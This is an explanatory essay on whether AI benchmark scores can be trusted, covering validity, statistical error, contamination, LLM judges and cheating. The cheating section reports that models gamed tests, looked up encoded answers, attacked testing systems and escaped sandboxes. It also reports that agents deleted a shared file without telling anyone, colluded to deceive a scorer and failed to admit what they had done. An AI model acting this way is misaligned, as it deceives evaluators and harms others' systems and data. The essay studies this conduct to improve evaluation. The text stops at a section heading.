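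Pollsters can describe millions of voters from a sample of a thousand because they know roughly who the voters are and can draw from them at random. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that involve understanding language, so a benchmark can't be a random sample of them. This seems to be the best reason to accept Raji and colleagues' argument against the word "general". It still allows benchmarks of well-defined tasks, which they support, and probably also allows treating success on many dissimilar benchmarks as rough evidence of breadth. For broader questions they recommend other methods, including systematic test suites, analysis of a system's errors, and ablation, in which researchers remove one component to see what it contributed.

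### How common are the weaknesses?

Raji and colleagues relied mainly on two famous cases, while Bean and colleagues surveyed the whole field. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, then used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini screened out most of the irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

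Of these papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of concepts like harmlessness usually are. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer someone's question, while 40.7% used at least some artificial tasks, such as answering questions about what the characters in a made-up conversation believe. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from whatever datasets were easy to obtain.

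Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. About a third (35.2%) compared it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, the most basic check of convergent validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These percentages are less exact than they look because the reviewers often disagreed. Two people coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their mean agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. One reviewer coded most of the other papers, and a second checked only how the answers fitted the categories. The difference between 53.4% and half therefore means little, but disagreement of this size probably couldn't turn 16.0% into a majority.

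The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which have been very influential, and it stops in 2024. The most closely watched tests have changed a lot since then. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, now lists AIME 2025 and several multiple-choice exams as legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its main index uses newer tests of office work, coding and science, along with some general ones. Leading benchmarks probably now include a larger share of realistic tasks, such as those in the Remote Labor Index.

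It is less clear that measurement has improved. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies from 2018 to mid-2026, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart reliably. This was true of 54.5% of benchmarks over five years old and 42.9% of those under two years old. Creating a new benchmark therefore delays saturation only briefly.

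### Eight recommendations and one benchmark

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and applied them to GSM8K, the set of school word problems.

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's makers did | What Bean and colleagues would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Described problems in basic arithmetic that probe informal reasoning, and named reading and logic as the sources of difficulty | A rating of how much reading and how much logic each problem demands |
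| Measure only that phenomenon | Gave their own models a calculator | Answers in the form of an expression such as 48 + 24, which the scoring program works out, so that all testers use the same setup |
| Build a representative dataset | Gave the problem writers varied starting prompts and had people check the results | Reworded versions of the questions, since small changes in wording can throw models off |
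| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Wrote everything from scratch | Nothing |
| Prepare for contamination | Took no specific measures | A private set of items, and a unique marker string that helps developers find the test in their training data |
| Use statistics to compare models | Used a large sample and reported variation over several runs | Nothing |
| Analyze the errors | No analysis | A classification of mistakes, which other researchers later produced and used to improve models |
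| Justify the benchmark's validity | Explained how it improved on older collections in quality and size | An account of how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

The missing error analysis matters when someone uses GSM8K to support a claim about reasoning. Suppose a strong model fails 50 of the 1,000 test problems, 40 of them because it misread the question. Differences between strong models would then mostly reflect how well they read the problems, and a developer who raised the score from 95% to 98% would have little basis for claiming better reasoning. An error analysis would show this with modest effort.

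A test could satisfy every item on the checklist and still predict nothing useful. Documentation helps readers judge validity, but evidence of validity has to come from comparing scores with something outside the benchmark.

### Why weak benchmarks stay in use

Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarks, published between 2014 and 2024. More than half had appeared since 2023. They started from well-cited critiques, then looked at the works those critiques cited and the works that cited them. This makes their review a good catalog of what can go wrong with benchmarks, but because it covers only critiques, it cannot show how often these problems occur.

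An image classifier that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays very accurately was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Most of the positive training images contained these drains, and the classifier's performance fell by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. The benchmark's images and labels were right, but its score did not measure how well the classifier detected collapsed lungs.

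Faults like this can persist because researchers seldom choose a benchmark for its validity. Eriksson and colleagues describe how a test can become a standard only because the developers of a popular model used it. Later researchers use the same test so that others can compare results, and peer reviewers come to expect it. A study of 3,765 benchmarks found that only a small minority had ever become widely used. Another study compared clinical benchmarks with medical practitioners' stated needs and found no benchmarks for the tasks they requested most urgently.

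For regulators, then, a benchmark's citation count is a poor guide to its quality. The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models have high-impact capabilities. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks cannot be the only basis for such decisions, or even the main one, and they ask for standard ways of assessing benchmarks. This seems right, but their review leaves out tests in which people question a model directly, so it does not show that the main alternative is any better.

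### Estimating abilities from many scores

Even if every benchmark is flawed, a collection of them may still be a decent measure, because flaws peculiar to one test tend to cancel out. Psychologists estimate personality traits from many survey questions for this reason. Kearns tried to do the same with the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles such as detecting sarcasm, counting objects and tracking items as people swap them.

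Larger models do better at almost everything, so scores on different tasks rise together whether or not the tasks share a particular skill. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, where 1 means that two tasks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could explain, the average fell to 0.48.

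One earlier method, a standard factor model from psychology, explains scores by a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to each task, but it ignores model size. On these data, it produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Ilić and Gignac found a similar factor in 2024 and named it "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns argues that it is largely a stand-in for size. Another earlier method, observational scaling laws from computer science, accounts for size but not for measurement error. If a task has confusing instructions, the method treats the resulting failures as a lack of ability.

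Kearns's structured capabilities model includes both size and error:

ability = w × ln(number of parameters) + remainder

score = (weight₁ × ability₁) + … + (weight₅ × ability₅) + error

If w is 0.5 for some ability (an invented value), a model with ten times the parameters of another should have an ability level about 1.15 higher (0.5 × ln 10). If a small model has more of the ability than its size predicts, the surplus goes into the remainder. If a model fails one task because of odd wording, the failure goes into the error and has little effect on the ability estimates.

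Before fitting the model, Kearns rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%. Apart from constants specific to each task, the formula is:

rescaled score = ln[(score − chance) ÷ (1 − score)]

On a task with four options, where guessing gives 25%, a score of 62.5% becomes 0 and a score of 90% becomes 1.87.

The result is three abilities, which are easier to interpret than a single general factor. The first appears even in fairly small models and matters most for counting and simple parsing. The second appears in larger models and matters for sarcasm and commonsense judgments about causes. The third, found mostly in the largest models, matters for tasks with many steps to track. These three account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns says that modeling size explicitly showed the general factor to be illusory. But a version with the rescaled scores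 and no term for size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so most of the change seems to come from the rescaling. Adding the size term improved the two measures of fit that penalize complexity but slightly worsened the others.

Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one task at a time, estimating abilities from the other 18, and using the lower-scoring 80% of models to predict how the top 20% would do on the hidden task.

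| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.56 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |

The new model did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that difference came from a single task, Temporal sequences.

So the improvement over the nearest rival is unproven, although both methods clearly do better than model size alone. All the tasks were multiple-choice puzzles from one collection, and Kearns named the abilities only after seeing which tasks they affected. A stricter test would state in advance which benchmarks should group together and then check. This work is probably most valuable for giving researchers a way to calculate convergent and discriminant validity. If a developer says that a new benchmark measures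 reasoning, others can ask how much its scores add to what model size and existing benchmarks predict.

### Do rankings hold up better than scores?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks but still defends them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. He develops the argument in his 2025 book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* and in an essay of the same title for the institute. Statisticians advise researchers to lock test data away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed over the same questions for years. The field made real progress even though this practice should have produced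 models that were good at the test and little else.

Hardt argues that benchmarks are useful for the way they rank models. Researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the previous best result, a practice that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), following Hardt, calls the "iron rule" of machine learning. For this purpose, a benchmark only has to rank the methods correctly, even if their scores are wrong.

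There is good evidence from image recognition that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores overstate their accuracy on new images. Recht et al. (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test. But models that had done better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones, and by a somewhat larger margin. For example, two models that scored 80% and 70% on the old test might score 68% and 57% on the new one (invented figures).

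*ImageNot* (2024) put the same idea to a harder test by training the main network designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on a new dataset, which was as large as ImageNet but made as different as possible in other respects. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt's group has also shown that rankings can be reliable even when the data is sloppy. When annotators are unreliable, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends collecting just one noisy label per item for benchmarking. Wrong labels are more of a concern when measuring a model's true accuracy.

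Language models have weakened this defense, as Hardt himself says. ImageNet-era models all trained on the same data, whereas each language model has trained on a different and mostly undisclosed collection of text. A weaker model may rank higher because it trained on more material resembling the test. Rankings can also vary widely between tasks. In Kearns's data, two similar tasks, both about recalling attributes from a list, had a rank correlation of 0.93, while a task on sports and one on working out who is lying had a rank correlation of only 0.11. Some of this variation is legitimate, since models can have different strengths.

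Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem, which Hardt compares to voting. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks and orders models by their average rank. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads, 1.33 to 1.67. Then the organizers add two weak models, which finish behind both on the first two tasks but between them on the third. A drops to fourth on that task and its average becomes 2.00, so B leads, although neither model's performance has changed. Hardt argues that some of this instability is unavoidable, and that it grows as the tasks become more diverse.

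One proposed remedy for unequal preparation is to fine-tune every model on the same task material before testing it. When researchers tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the models' rankings agreed far better across benchmarks than they did under direct testing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect with a method that needs no separate training data. The models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, but the two rankings became much more alike after equal preparation. Benchmarks whose rankings agreed from the start still agreed afterwards.

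Rankings hold up better than absolute scores, but for language models this is well supported only when the models have had equal preparation for the test. Such a ranking measures a model's potential, which is what a researcher comparing training methods wants to know. Most customers use a model as the developer delivers it, and for them a model that has already practiced their kind of task is the better choice. Equal preparation also doesn't help when models are too capable for people to grade reliably. Hardt finds that using other models as judges helps only a little in that case, because even the best statistical correction for a judge's bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

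A ranking also cannot support most of the claims that developers make to the public. A ranking of ten models, for example, does not show which of them, if any, are reliable enough to prepare a tax return. Claims about success rates, or that a model falls below some threshold of danger, depend on absolute scores, the part of a benchmark result that replicates worst.

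## Can a reported score be trusted?

A well-designed benchmark can still produce a misleading score. The model may have been lucky with the questions, seen them in training, or cheated. The developer may have published the best of many results, or the grader may have made mistakes. Each problem has its own check, ranging from a line of arithmetic to days of reading logs, and a published score rarely comes with enough detail to show which checks anyone carried out.

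### How much of a score is luck?

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error estimates how far its score would typically move with a different sample:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95% of the time, the score is within 1.96 standard errors of the rate the model would achieve over all such questions. Suppose model A scores 82% on 500 questions and model B scores 80%. B's standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or 1.8 percentage points, so its score is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. A's is uncertain by nearly as much. Squaring the two uncertainties, adding them and taking the square root gives the uncertainty of the difference, 4.9 points, which is more than twice A's lead.

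The models answered the same questions, but this calculation treats them as if they had answered different ones. Anyone with the individual answers can compare the models more precisely.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 380 | 30 |
| A wrong | 20 | 70 |

Only the 50 questions on which the models disagree help to tell them apart. The standard error of the paired difference is roughly √(30 + 20) ÷ 500, or 1.4 points, which gives a margin of error of 2.8 points. A's true lead could plausibly be anything from −0.8 to 4.8 points, so the test has not established that A is better. A fair coin tossed 50 times would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about one time in five. If the models kept disagreeing at the same rate, the benchmark would need about 960 questions before a two-point lead just exceeded its margin of error.

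A paired comparison of two models takes no extra testing, but it requires each model's result on every question, and developers often publish only total scores. Bean and colleagues found that even simpler statistics are uncommon.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Suppose the 500 questions cover 100 passages, with five questions each, and results on the same passage have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented value). The variance of the score is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The 500 questions give about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the uncertainty of B's score grows from 3.5 to 6.1 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on some popular benchmarks the standard error was more than three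 times as large after correcting for such clusters.

A model can also answer the same question differently each time. Suppose B always solves 350 of the 500 questions, never solves 50, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 100. Its expected score is 80%, but two runs would differ by at least two points about one time in six. Averaging ten runs reduces the uncertainty of the score from 3.5 points to 3.0. More runs could not reduce it below 2.9, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which questions were chosen for the test.

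Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams, recommends starting with only 20 to 50 tasks and running several trials of each. On 50 tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of 11 points, but early changes to a product often have effects large enough to detect anyway. A sample that small would be a poor basis for claiming that one leading model is slightly better than another.

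### Publishing the best of many results

An error bar shows how much chance could have affected one result, but it understates the likely error when someone picked that result because it was high. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented this kind of selection in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. A few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

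Suppose a developer tests ten variants on the 500 questions, and each has a true success rate of 80%. If their luck is independent, the best of the ten will score about 82.8% on average, and the best of 27 about 83.6%. Variants of one model share many mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller, but it would still be enough to produce a two-point lead without any real improvement. It is sensible to choose the variant with the highest score, but a mistake to report that score by itself. The developer should test the chosen variant again on new questions, or publish the scores of all the variants.

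Developers can also choose how to count success over repeated attempts. Anthropic's guide distinguishes between the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts and the chance that it succeeds in all k. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, those chances are 98% and 42% over three attempts. A developer could truthfully publish 98%, 75% or 42% for the same agent. The 98% figure suits a programmer who can check each attempt and keep the one that works, while the 42% figure suits a company whose customers expect the right answer every time.

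Access to tools can affect a score as much as the number of attempts. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report in *BeyondBench* that GPT-5's accuracy on a set of computer-generated puzzles fell by 16.8% without tools, while that of the much smaller GPT-5-nano fell by 44.0%. The size of the gap between the two models therefore depends on whether they had tools, which a results table may not mention. Even changing the order of multiple-choice answers affected performance in a study of 11 models that Ananya describes in a Science News article, *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*.

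According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's launch figures, the company reported a score of 99.9% for that model on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, while independent evaluators got 63%. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 37 points, so the two test setups presumably differed in some important way. Using the same setup for every model doesn't always solve the problem, though, because a model may do badly in software written for a competitor. It seems reasonable to publish one result under common conditions and another under the developer's preferred conditions, as long as comparisons between companies use the same kind of result.

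### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can be unintentional, because developers gather training text from the web, where many benchmarks and their answers are available. Ananya notes that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of the BIG-bench and DROP benchmarks.

Suppose a model can solve 70% of a kind of problem and has memorized the answers to 40% of the test. It gets the memorized 40% right, plus 70% of the remaining 60%, for a score of 82%. A weaker model that can solve only 30% of the problems, with the same 40% memorized, scores 58%. Contamination adds 12 points to the stronger model's score and 28 to the weaker one's, so it makes the two models look more alike than they are.

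A developer can search its training data for the test questions, although a search for exact matches will miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually can't see the data and have to infer contamination from the scores. One way is to write new questions that match the old ones as closely as possible. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and checked that the two sets were similar in difficulty and number of solution steps.

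The worst-affected models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while many of the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorization. The affected models could still solve many of the new problems, so their GSM8K scores overstated an ability they did have.

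Another method compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench* from programming contest problems with known publication dates. The scores of DeepSeek's coding models dropped sharply on problems that one contest site had published since September 2023, while those of OpenAI's GPT models were relatively stable. This approach takes little effort because new contest problems appear all the time. But newer problems may also be harder, so a drop is more convincing when other models tested on the same problems don't show it.

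Srivastava and colleagues avoid old questions by having a program generate new ones. BeyondBench has 44 kinds of task, from sorting lists to sudoku. For each problem, the program picks the settings at random and a solver works out every correct answer. If a problem has several solutions, a model may give any of them. The program also leaves out problems whose solution would exceed the model's output limit. Solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks, for example, takes at least 255 moves, or about 3,060 tokens when written out.

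Most of the tasks have more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. Srivastava and colleagues reason that even if a training set contained 10¹² problems of one kind, the chance that it included a given new one would be below one in a thousand. Two of the tasks have only somewhat more than 10¹² possible problems, so the bound guarantees very little for them, though no real training set would consist of such puzzles. The bound also applies only to exact copies. A model that has practiced thousands of Tower of Hanoi puzzles will have an advantage on the next one. Srivastava and colleagues count this as genuine learning, which is fair if the claim is about solving such puzzles but more doubtful if it is about reasoning in general.

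The 101 models tested often did badly on the hardest tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, averaged 56.2%, and the open model Llama 3.3 70B averaged 27.2%. The puzzles differ in kind and difficulty from the questions in older benchmarks, so these results do not show that the models' scores on those benchmarks came from contamination. Only a matched comparison such as GSM1k can separate the effect of contamination from the effect of these differences.

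Contamination may still matter a great deal for the strongest models. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting security flaws, and 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. People publish detailed write-ups of known flaws, so the model may have read how to exploit many of those in the original test. The new flaws may also be harder, so memory may not explain the whole 61-point drop. Even so, the 39% is a better guide to what the model can do to unfamiliar software.

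Some testers now keep their questions secret. This prevents most contamination, at the cost that outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good.

### Errors by the grader

A program can grade a sum reliably, but grading gets harder as tasks become more realistic. Anthropic's guide describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to help a customer book a flight. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for, and the grader marked it as a failure. In another benchmark, some tasks asked for a script without specifying where to save it, but the grading program looked in only one place. Grading errors like these make scores too low. According to the guide, when a strong model fails every one of many trials of a task, the task is more likely to be broken than the model is to be incapable.

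Testers often use another language model to judge reports, conversations and other open-ended work, because human judges are slow and expensive. The judge's scores may measure something other than what the tester cares about. Türkoğlu recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a model on selected conversations. Its scores on a conversation test judged by GPT-4 went up, but its scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge hardly changed. The model may have become better to talk to, but the higher scores from GPT-4 didn't show that it knew more.

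A judge with known error rates can still be useful. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to use one to test whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. People first label a small sample of answers as good or bad, and the judge labels the same sample. Comparing the labels gives the judge's detection rate d (the share of bad answers it flags) and its false alarm rate f (the share of good answers it flags). The judge then labels a much larger set alone. The share it will flag there is, on average:

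share flagged = f + (d − f) × true failure rate

Suppose a company will accept a failure rate below 10%, and its judge detects 60% of bad answers and flags 2% of good ones. (These figures are invented.) If the model's true failure rate is 13%, the judge will flag 0.02 + 0.58 × 0.13, or 9.5%, of its answers. The company would approve the model if it treated the flagged share as the failure rate. By the same formula, a true failure rate of 10% produces a flagged share of 7.8%, so the company should accept only a flagged share below 7.8%.

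Even that limit is too generous, because d and f are themselves estimates from a small sample. Feng and colleagues therefore subtract a safety margin. If α is the acceptable failure rate and α′ the translated limit, a model passes when the flagged share is below:

α′ − 1.645 × √(α′(1 − α′)/N + α²d(1 − d)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀)

N is the number of answers that only the judge labeled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the human-labeled sample. The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of passing a model that is exactly at the limit at about 5%. If people labeled 400 answers, 50 of them bad, and the judge labeled another 10,000, the limit drops to 6.15%. Having the judge label a million answers would raise it only to about 6.2%, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human-labeled sample.

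The company could also skip the judge and rely on its 400 human labels. For each option, the table shows the true failure rate at which a model would have about an even chance of passing. A higher rate is better here because a model at the 10% limit has the same chance of passing every test.

| Test | Even chance of passing at |
|---|---|
| 400 human labels only | 7.5% |
| Adding a judge that detects 60% of bad answers | 7.2% |
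| Adding a judge that detects 96% of bad answers | 8.6% |

The weak judge makes the test slightly worse, despite adding 10,000 labels, while the good judge improves it about as much as tripling the human labels would. This gain can exceed Hardt's limit of a doubling because that limit applies only when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging. Both results agree with Feng and colleagues' proof that their method beats direct human labeling only if the judge is good enough.

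The correction depends on the judge making errors at the same rates in the large set as in the human-labeled sample. This assumption can easily fail when developers have trained the new model to score well with a similar judge, or when its answers are more polished than those in the sample. Testers should therefore label a new sample when either the judge or the tested model changes, which removes some of the savings from using a judge.

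### When the tested model cheats

Keeping test answers out of the training data does not help if a model can look them up during the test. Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the encoded answers online and decoded them, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers call this kind of behavior reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut that the task was not meant to allow.

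*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. The tests were hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted area. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computer running the test. In one exercise, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and this set off a security alert.

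Cheating can greatly inflate a score. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and audited every transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did. The average pass rate under the ordinary instructions was 41.5%, but counting only tasks solved without cheating lowered it to 26.1%. More than a third of the passes were therefore invalid.

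Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest of three prompts, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more with a stricter prompt, but this may be chance, since the study's 1,518 transcripts work out to one attempt per model, task and prompt. With 23 attempts, a single model's pass rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points, so the averages are much more reliable than the results for individual models.

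Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, gives the broadest public comparison of cheating rates. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one of them, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done. The rates for some of the models are:

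| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX's AI division) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and the bottom of this table is far too large to be luck. Differences among the leaders are less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate could plausibly be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's figure or nearly as high as Gemini 4 Neon's. The 25 scenarios also share 11 environments, so they are probably clustered, like questions about one passage. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

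These rates should not be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, because an agent can cheat only where a test has a loophole, and loopholes differ between benchmarks. The rates do suggest that a ranking on any test with loopholes may partly reflect how readily each model exploits them.

A model's cheating rate can also depend on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When the instructions made clear that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the rest. A rate measured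 on agents working alone may therefore be much too low for agents that share their work, and their runs are not independent trials.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to have no contact with each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

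### Why someone has to read the transcripts

AISI found that asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better as evidence, because models often cheated without mentioning it there.

Automatic detection works better. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems that were easy to cheat on, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. They compared human review with three detectors: extra tests hidden from the agent, a check for edited test files, and a language model that read what the agent had done. The language model was highly effective in clear cases. AISI uses a similar monitor but treats its counts as a lower bound, since it may miss some attempts.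 AISI also has people review the transcripts for the capability results it publishes.

Reading transcripts can reveal problems that no cheating detector would look for. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, published by the evaluation software company Arize, recounts an example that Anthropic's Marius Buleandra gave in a talk at an Arize conference. Buleandra tested a new model on data analysis tasks and found that it beat its predecessor by nine points. Before sending the result to Anthropic's researchers as evidence of a real gain in ability, he read the transcripts. The new model habitually added a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This is ordinary good practice, but it happened to avoid a defect in the testing software that the older model kept running into. When Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

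The new model had not cheated, and the grader had presumably applied the same rules to both models. The nine-point difference was real and repeatable but not caused mainly by better data analysis, so a larger test would only have made it look more certain.

Transcripts can run to hours of activity, so people increasingly need software to pick out the parts worth reading. Arize recommends comparing two models' runs side by side, starting with the cases where their results diverged. This is practical advice, but it depends on the software picking out the right parts. Based on its own reviews, AISI claims only that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in its published results without being caught.

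## What would show that a model understands or reasons?

A score that passes every check for luck, contamination and cheating may still not show how the model arrived at its answers. This matters little for a general claim about a success rate, but an attribution claim, such as "the model reasons", is usually about that process. The evidence an attribution claim needs depends on what "understands" and "reasons" mean, and people use these words in at least three ways.

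In one sense, a model understands fractions if it handles them correctly however a problem is worded, even in unfamiliar settings. Sufficiently varied tests can directly support the claim that a model has this kind of understanding, and a failure caused by an irrelevant change in wording counts against it.

In another sense, a model understands only if it represents quantities internally and uses those representations to reach its answer. Two models with identical scores could then differ in understanding, so researchers also need evidence about how each one computes its answers.

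In a third sense, understanding requires contact with the world, which the octopus on the telegraph cable lacked. The relevant evidence is mostly about how a system learned and what it is connected to, such as whether it trained on images or on the results of its own actions.

### Clever Hans and control conditions

Clever Hans was a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognize playing cards, tapping out its answers with a hoof. People suspected its trainer of signaling, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry concluded in 1904 that its abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions more carefully. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and also when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans stopped tapping when it saw slight, involuntary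 changes in the questioner's expression. Pfungst could not suppress these changes in his own face.

The inquiry's control condition ruled out only a dishonest trainer. When the questioner knew the answer, Hans was likely to answer correctly whether or not it could count, so even a thousand correct answers had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Correct answers were better evidence of counting when the questioner did not know the answer, because then only a horse that could count was likely to succeed.

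The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses this case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. She argues that AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study infants and animals, which also cannot be taken at their word, and she proposes six principles:

1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human traits in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling is actually terrified.
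2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design control conditions for other strategies that could produce the same behavior.
3. Vary the test items to see whether success survives changes that should not matter.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a performance.
5. Distinguish performance from competence, since a system may have an ability that the test prevents it from showing.
6. Analyze errors, and value negative results.

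Psychologists sometimes spend many years applying the second principle. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill while another puppet pushed it up or a third pushed it down. Nearly all then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful individuals. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scenes with the helper. When it bounced in both kinds of scene, the infants showed no preference. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows might have hidden the climber's goal. A group of 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants, and in 2024 they reported no significant preference for the helper.

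The fifth principle protects against the opposite mistake, which is to treat a failed test as proof that an ability is missing. A failure, like a success, can have more than one explanation. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he inferred that they do not know it still exists. Many later researchers think the infants do know, but forget to search or cannot coordinate the movements.

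### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

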